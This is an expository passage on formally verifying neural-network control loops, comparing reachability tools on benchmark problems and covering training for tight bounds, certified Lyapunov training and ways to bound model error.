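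The main test of CLIPPER uses problems from an annual event for tools that verify control loops with neural network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues ran all the tools themselves on one workstation. The table gives times in seconds. A dash means the tool reached no conclusion, and an asterisk means the loop does not meet its requirement, so the time is for computing the reachable sets.

| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
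|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Pendulum* | 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – | – |
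| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |

Akinwande and colleagues count 10 of 12 problems as solved by CLIPPER, 8 by CORA, 7 by immrax and 4 by CROWN-Reach. These counts include results on the four problems marked with an asterisk, where there was nothing to prove. Without those, CLIPPER proved six, CORA five, immrax three and CROWN-Reach one. CORA, which uses zonotopes, computed the smallest final set on six problems, and CLIPPER on two. CLIPPER's clearest advantage is on attitude control and the airplane, where CORA reached no conclusion.

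No tool solved the docking problem, although it has only four state variables and a linear plant. One likely reason is the narrow margin between the spacecraft's speed and its limit. The speed must stay below 0.2 plus 0.002054 times the distance from the target. At the nearest corner of the starting box, the speed can be 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation makes the proof fail.

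The comparison puts CROWN-Reach at a disadvantage. The competition's official report, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), describes it as a tool for continuous-time plants. It bounds the controller with CROWN and the plant with Taylor models, then combines the two symbolically so that the control input still depends on the state. It also splits the set of states to get tighter bounds. Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code to run it in discrete time. They kept its competition settings and also checked the other tools' settings, but the four problems it solved don't measure how well it does on the continuous-time problems it was built for.

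All the tools analysed plants discretized by Euler's method, which adds the current rate of change times the time step to the state. With a long step, the discretized plant can behave very differently from the original. TORA is a cart on a spring, steered by a rotating weight, and TORA 1 requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2. Akinwande and colleagues list a time step of 1, a starting position x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7, and a starting velocity x₂ between −0.7 and −0.6. One step changes the position to x₁ + x₂ and the velocity to x₂ − x₁, plus at most 0.1 in either direction from the weight. After three steps, the position is below −2.3 for every starting state, whatever the controller does. Yet the full comparison lists five of its six tools as certifying this problem. Either the runs used a different system from the printed one, perhaps with a shorter integration step, or these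 results are wrong. Leaving the problem out reduces CLIPPER's proofs to five and CORA's to four.

The official 2025 event had five participants: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the event aims to show what current tools can do, not to rank them. Its twelve benchmarks include an aircraft collision-avoidance system that is missing from the comparison with CLIPPER. Results were similar to the previous year's, though CORA and NNV were slightly faster on some problems. On the pendulum and attitude control, immrax's results differed from the others because it models the controller as updating its command continuously, while the benchmarks hold each command fixed until the next sample. The comparison with CLIPPER uses only plants given by equations, so it doesn't show which tool would do best on a loop with a dynamics network.

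## Training both networks for tight bounds and allowing for model error

The verifiers in the last section kept the networks fixed and split the box of states until the bounds were tight enough. An engineer who trains the networks can also look for weights that make the bounds tight from the start. A proof about the physical plant must still allow for the dynamics network's prediction error.

### Equal predictions, different bounds

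Suppose the plant follows x′ = 0.5x for x in [−1, 1]. Two residual models of the form x′ = x + d(x) reproduce it exactly:

Model A: d(x) = 0.5·ReLU(1 − x) − 0.5

Model B: d(x) = 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(−x) + 10.5·ReLU(1 − x) − 10.5

The neuron with input 1 − x is always active, so model A has no relaxation error and its bounds on the next state are exactly −0.5 and 0.5. In model B, the first two terms add up to 10x and the rest equals −10.5x, so the total is also −0.5x. But the first two neurons are unstable and their relaxation errors don't cancel, so even with the best slopes, the bounds are −5 and 5.

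Both models have zero prediction error, so training on prediction error alone can produce either. To see the effect of adding tightness to the objective, we can replace the 10 in model B with c and the 10.5 with c + 0.5. Every c gives the same predictions, but for c ≥ 1 the computed interval has width c. The derivative of this width with respect to c is 1, so gradient steps lower c until it reaches 1, where the bounds become exact.

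Automatic differentiation can compute such derivatives for whole networks because the backward pass of bound propagation consists of matrix products and simple formulas for the lines. Alpha-CROWN differentiates the bound with respect to the slopes, and certified training differentiates it with respect to the weights. Li and colleagues cite this as a practical advantage over satisfiability solvers such as dReal.

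### Penalizing wide reachable sets

Shen and Chou train dynamics networks this way with DiffReach. Each training example is a recorded stretch of motion with T control inputs. The network predicts the whole stretch, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. DiffReach then bounds the predictions for all starting states within a distance ε of the recorded one, under the same control inputs. For M stretches, the loss is

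L = (1/MT) Σ ω_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + (λ/M) Σ log(1 + V)

The first sum measures the prediction error over all stretches and time steps, with weights ω_t that grow over time. The second sum runs over the stretches. V is the width of a stretch's reachable sets, summed over all time steps and state variables, and λ sets the weight of tightness relative to accuracy.

The logarithm keeps a few huge sets from dominating the gradient. Its derivative is 1/(1 + V), which is 0.5 at V = 1 but only about 0.001 at V = 1,000. V sums widths in different units, such as metres and radians, so the choice of units affects which variable training tightens most.

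Early in training, sets can become so large that the loss gives poor gradients. Shen and Chou therefore begin with one-step predictions and lengthen the horizon on a logarithmic schedule. Meanwhile, they shrink ε from a larger initial value to its target value, so training never combines the widest starting sets with the longest horizon.

The width penalty can also distort the model. A reachable set can be wide because the relaxation is loose or because the plant spreads nearby states apart, and the penalty reduces both kinds of width. Suppose the plant is x′ = 1.1x, the model is x′ = ax, and the training states are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. With one-step predictions, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the loss is smallest at a ≈ 1.075. Over 20 steps, the model then magnifies a small deviation 4.3 times, while the plant magnifies it 6.7 times, so bounds that are exact for the model are too narrow for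 the plant.

The controllers' loss includes the same width penalty, but its first term measures how much their control inputs and the resulting states differ from recorded ones. In the pushing task, the state consists of the T-shaped object's position and angle and the pusher's position. Shen and Chou first trained a discrete-time dynamics network for planning, then a continuous-time one, and finally a controller with the continuous-time network held fixed. Controller training therefore could not adjust the dynamics networks to make the final loop easier to bound.

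### Results on pushing and quadrotor tasks

Shen and Chou used 1,000 random starting sets to compare networks trained with and without the penalty. The penalty made the reachable sets substantially tighter on both the pushing and the quadrotor tasks. They plot the accompanying loss in accuracy and describe it as slight.

To judge how much larger the computed sets still were than the true ones, they ran 64 sampled states from each starting set through the true dynamics and measured the box around the results. The sets computed for networks trained with the penalty were much closer to these boxes. The comparison can also help detect models that contract too much, since their computed sets could be smaller than the sampled ones. But 64 samples can easily miss the extremes of a set with five or more state variables.

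The bounds were less reliable over long horizons. Without splitting, for example, the bounds for the quadrotor's controller grew to infinity on 42 percent of the trajectories. Shen and Chou name long horizons and contact between objects as open problems.

Shen and Chou also tested whether the networks and their bounds help a robot plan. Their planner repeatedly chose a sequence of control inputs and penalized plans whose reachable sets were unsafe or large. With little or no disturbance, it succeeded about as often as an ordinary planner. Under large disturbances, the ordinary planner with ordinary networks failed much more often than the new one, especially on the quadrotor. In one failed run, the ordinary planner put the pusher too close to the T-shaped object, and an unintended contact pushed the object permanently off course. On a real robot arm, the new planner ran about ten times per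 second, but Shen and Chou give no success rate for that test.

### Training for a requirement

DiffReach's loss makes reachable sets smaller but does not encode any particular requirement. Training for a Lyapunov condition does target a requirement, and it traditionally relies on counterexamples. A search finds states that violate the condition, training adjusts the weights to reduce the violation at those states, and the two steps repeat. Li and colleagues note that this method typically needs specially designed initial weights and may produce networks that are hard to verify.

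For example, if the next state must stay below 1, neither model A nor model B has a counterexample. A loss based on counterexamples is therefore zero for both, and training on it does not change model B. A certified loss is instead the amount by which the computed upper limit exceeds 1. This is 4 for model B, and training lowers it to zero by reducing c to 2.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, apply such a loss to the condition that V must decrease wherever V(x) < ρ. As before, F(x) stands for V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x), which must not be positive. Let s(x) be the total distance by which the next state's components leave the box B. The violation at a state x is

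G(x) = min(ρ − V(x), max(0, F(x)) + s(x))

A state satisfies the requirement if G(x) ≤ 0. A single bound on G over all of B would be far too loose to train with, so the method, CT-BaB, divides B into cells and computes an upper bound on G for each. The loss averages the positive parts of these bounds, with a small safety margin. It also includes the worst violation that a gradient search finds in each cell, which helps remove counterexamples quickly.

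After each pass through the cells, the program halves those that still fail. It tries splitting each cell along every state variable and keeps the split that gives the lowest loss. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the number of cells grew from 46,336 to 29 million. Another term in the loss rewards a large region with V(x) < ρ. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states to certify.

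The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-guided networks of Yang and colleagues. Region size is the volume of the certified part of the region of attraction, and the times cover only the final verification. The verifier starts from the whole box by default, but Shi and colleagues also let it start from the cells left over from training.

| Loop | Counterexamples: time | Region | CT-BaB: time from whole box | Time from training cells | Region |
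|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 s | 239 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Planar quadrotor with sensor readings only | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the planar quadrotor, the new weights alone made verification about 27 times faster, and reusing the cells from training raised the speedup to 80 times. For the quadrotor with only sensor readings, the verifier needed to reuse those cells to finish within 12 hours. The verified region for this second quadrotor is 164 times larger than before, which in eight dimensions means sides about 1.9 times as long. The verified regions still fill only about 1 percent of the search box for the first quadrotor and 0.1 percent for the second.

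Training itself often takes longer than it does with counterexamples, though Shi and colleagues report the lowest total time on the hardest loop. Li and colleagues report a smaller speedup, fivefold for verifying a planar quadrotor, but don't describe the runs. All of these plants have known equations. A dynamics network could replace those equations in the graph, but Shi and colleagues don't test this.

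None of the three methods replaces a final verification run:

| Training method | What the loss measures | What the final run must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided | Violations at the states found so far | The condition on the whole box |
| CT-BaB | Upper bounds on the violation in every cell, plus violations found by search | The condition on every cell, with the final weights |
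| DiffReach | Prediction error and the widths of reachable sets from recorded states | The actual requirement, for the starting set and horizon in use |

At the end of CT-BaB training for the quadrotor with sensor readings, 6 percent of the cells were still undecided, and the verifier examined 2.7 billion subdomains to settle them. Bounds computed earlier in training become invalid whenever the weights change. Shi and colleagues suggest more training if the final verification fails, but they warn that verification may never succeed when there are too many state variables.

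### Model error as another input

Even a successful final run covers only the learned plant, as Shen and Chou note about their own guarantees. To extend a proof to the physical plant, the engineer adds an error term w to the residual model:

x′ = x + d(x, u) + w

Model error can be represented by a term w added to the model's predicted next state. If w ranges over a box that contains every difference between the plant's next state and the prediction, the computed bounds cover the plant's real next state. In the graph, w is another input, like the disturbances in earlier sections. The addition passes the coefficient row v to w unchanged, so if |w_i| ≤ W_i, the error term reduces one step's lower bound by Σ |v_i| W_i.

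Over many steps, each error passes through all later copies of the loop. Take a plant with d(x, u) = 0.1x + u, a starting state of exactly 0, and errors of up to 0.01 per step. With no control, the loop multiplies every deviation by 1.1 per step, and with the controller u = −0.2x it multiplies it by 0.9. For a factor a, the largest deviation after T steps is

0.01·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)) = 0.01·(a^T − 1)/(a − 1)

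| Factor per step | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 1.1 | 0.573 | 11.6 |

In the contracting loop, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 0.1. In the expanding loop, the first error alone grows to 0.061 by step 20, and the total grows without limit. A program that stores a box for the control input at each step leaves out the controller's correction, so it multiplies errors by 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 per step instead of 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. After 20 steps, it reports a deviation of up to 6.3 when the actual deviation is at most 0.088.

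These sums also show how much the accuracy lost in training widens the bound. If a width penalty raises the error limit from 0.010 to 0.012, the 20-step bound grows by 0.018 in the contracting loop and by 0.115 in the expanding one. The penalty is worthwhile only if it reduces relaxation error by more than that. DiffReach's loss counts prediction error and set width separately, so it doesn't include this comparison.

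Stability proofs can include the error as well. Li and colleagues replace the Lyapunov condition by

V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) measures the size of the error and is at most ν. If the condition holds wherever V(x) ≤ ρ, the next state stays in the box, and ν/κ ≤ ρ, then V never rises above ρ. In the contracting example, V(x) = |x| and ψ(w) = |w| satisfy the condition with κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.01. The ratio ν/κ is 0.1, the same limit as in the sum above. With a persistent error, the proof shows that the state settles near the target, but not that it converges to it.

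### Worst-case and statistical error bounds

The proof still needs a value for the error limit W. A worst-case bound must hold for every state and control input in the computed sets. Since a larger W makes these sets wider, the engineer has to check at the end that they are still within the region where W is valid.

A verifier can compute such a bound if the network approximates equations that engineers trust, by putting both into one graph and bounding their difference. For a plant known only from recorded motion, the engineer has to assume a limit on how fast the error can change between measured points. Suppose the error is at most 0.005 at every measured point and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Proving W = 0.01 then requires a measurement within 0.005 of every possible input. The pushing task has five state variables and two control inputs. If each ranges over [−1, 1] and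 distance means the largest difference in any variable, this takes 200⁷, or about 10¹⁶, measurements. Contact can also change the object's motion abruptly, so the assumed limit may not hold.

A statistical bound needs far less data. Shen and Chou suggest conformal prediction, which sets the limit from errors on data not used in training. For a 20-step loop, the engineer could record 99 new runs and note the largest one-step error in each. The 95th smallest of these 99 errors becomes W. If the next run comes from the same conditions, all its errors stay within W with at least 95 percent probability. The bound propagation covers every sequence of errors within W, so the physical state stays inside the computed sets with at least the same probability.

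Calibrating W on whole runs matters because the chances of failure at each step can add up. If W covered each step with 99 percent probability, the probability that it covers all 20 steps could be as low as 80 percent.

A worst-case W makes the result hold for every starting state in the box, whereas a conformal W makes it hold only for a randomly drawn run. Under a conformal W, runs from one corner of the box could fail every time if few runs start there. The 95 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 99 runs can give a limit that covers less than 95 percent of future runs. Because a new controller takes the plant through different states, the engineer has to record new calibration runs after every retraining.
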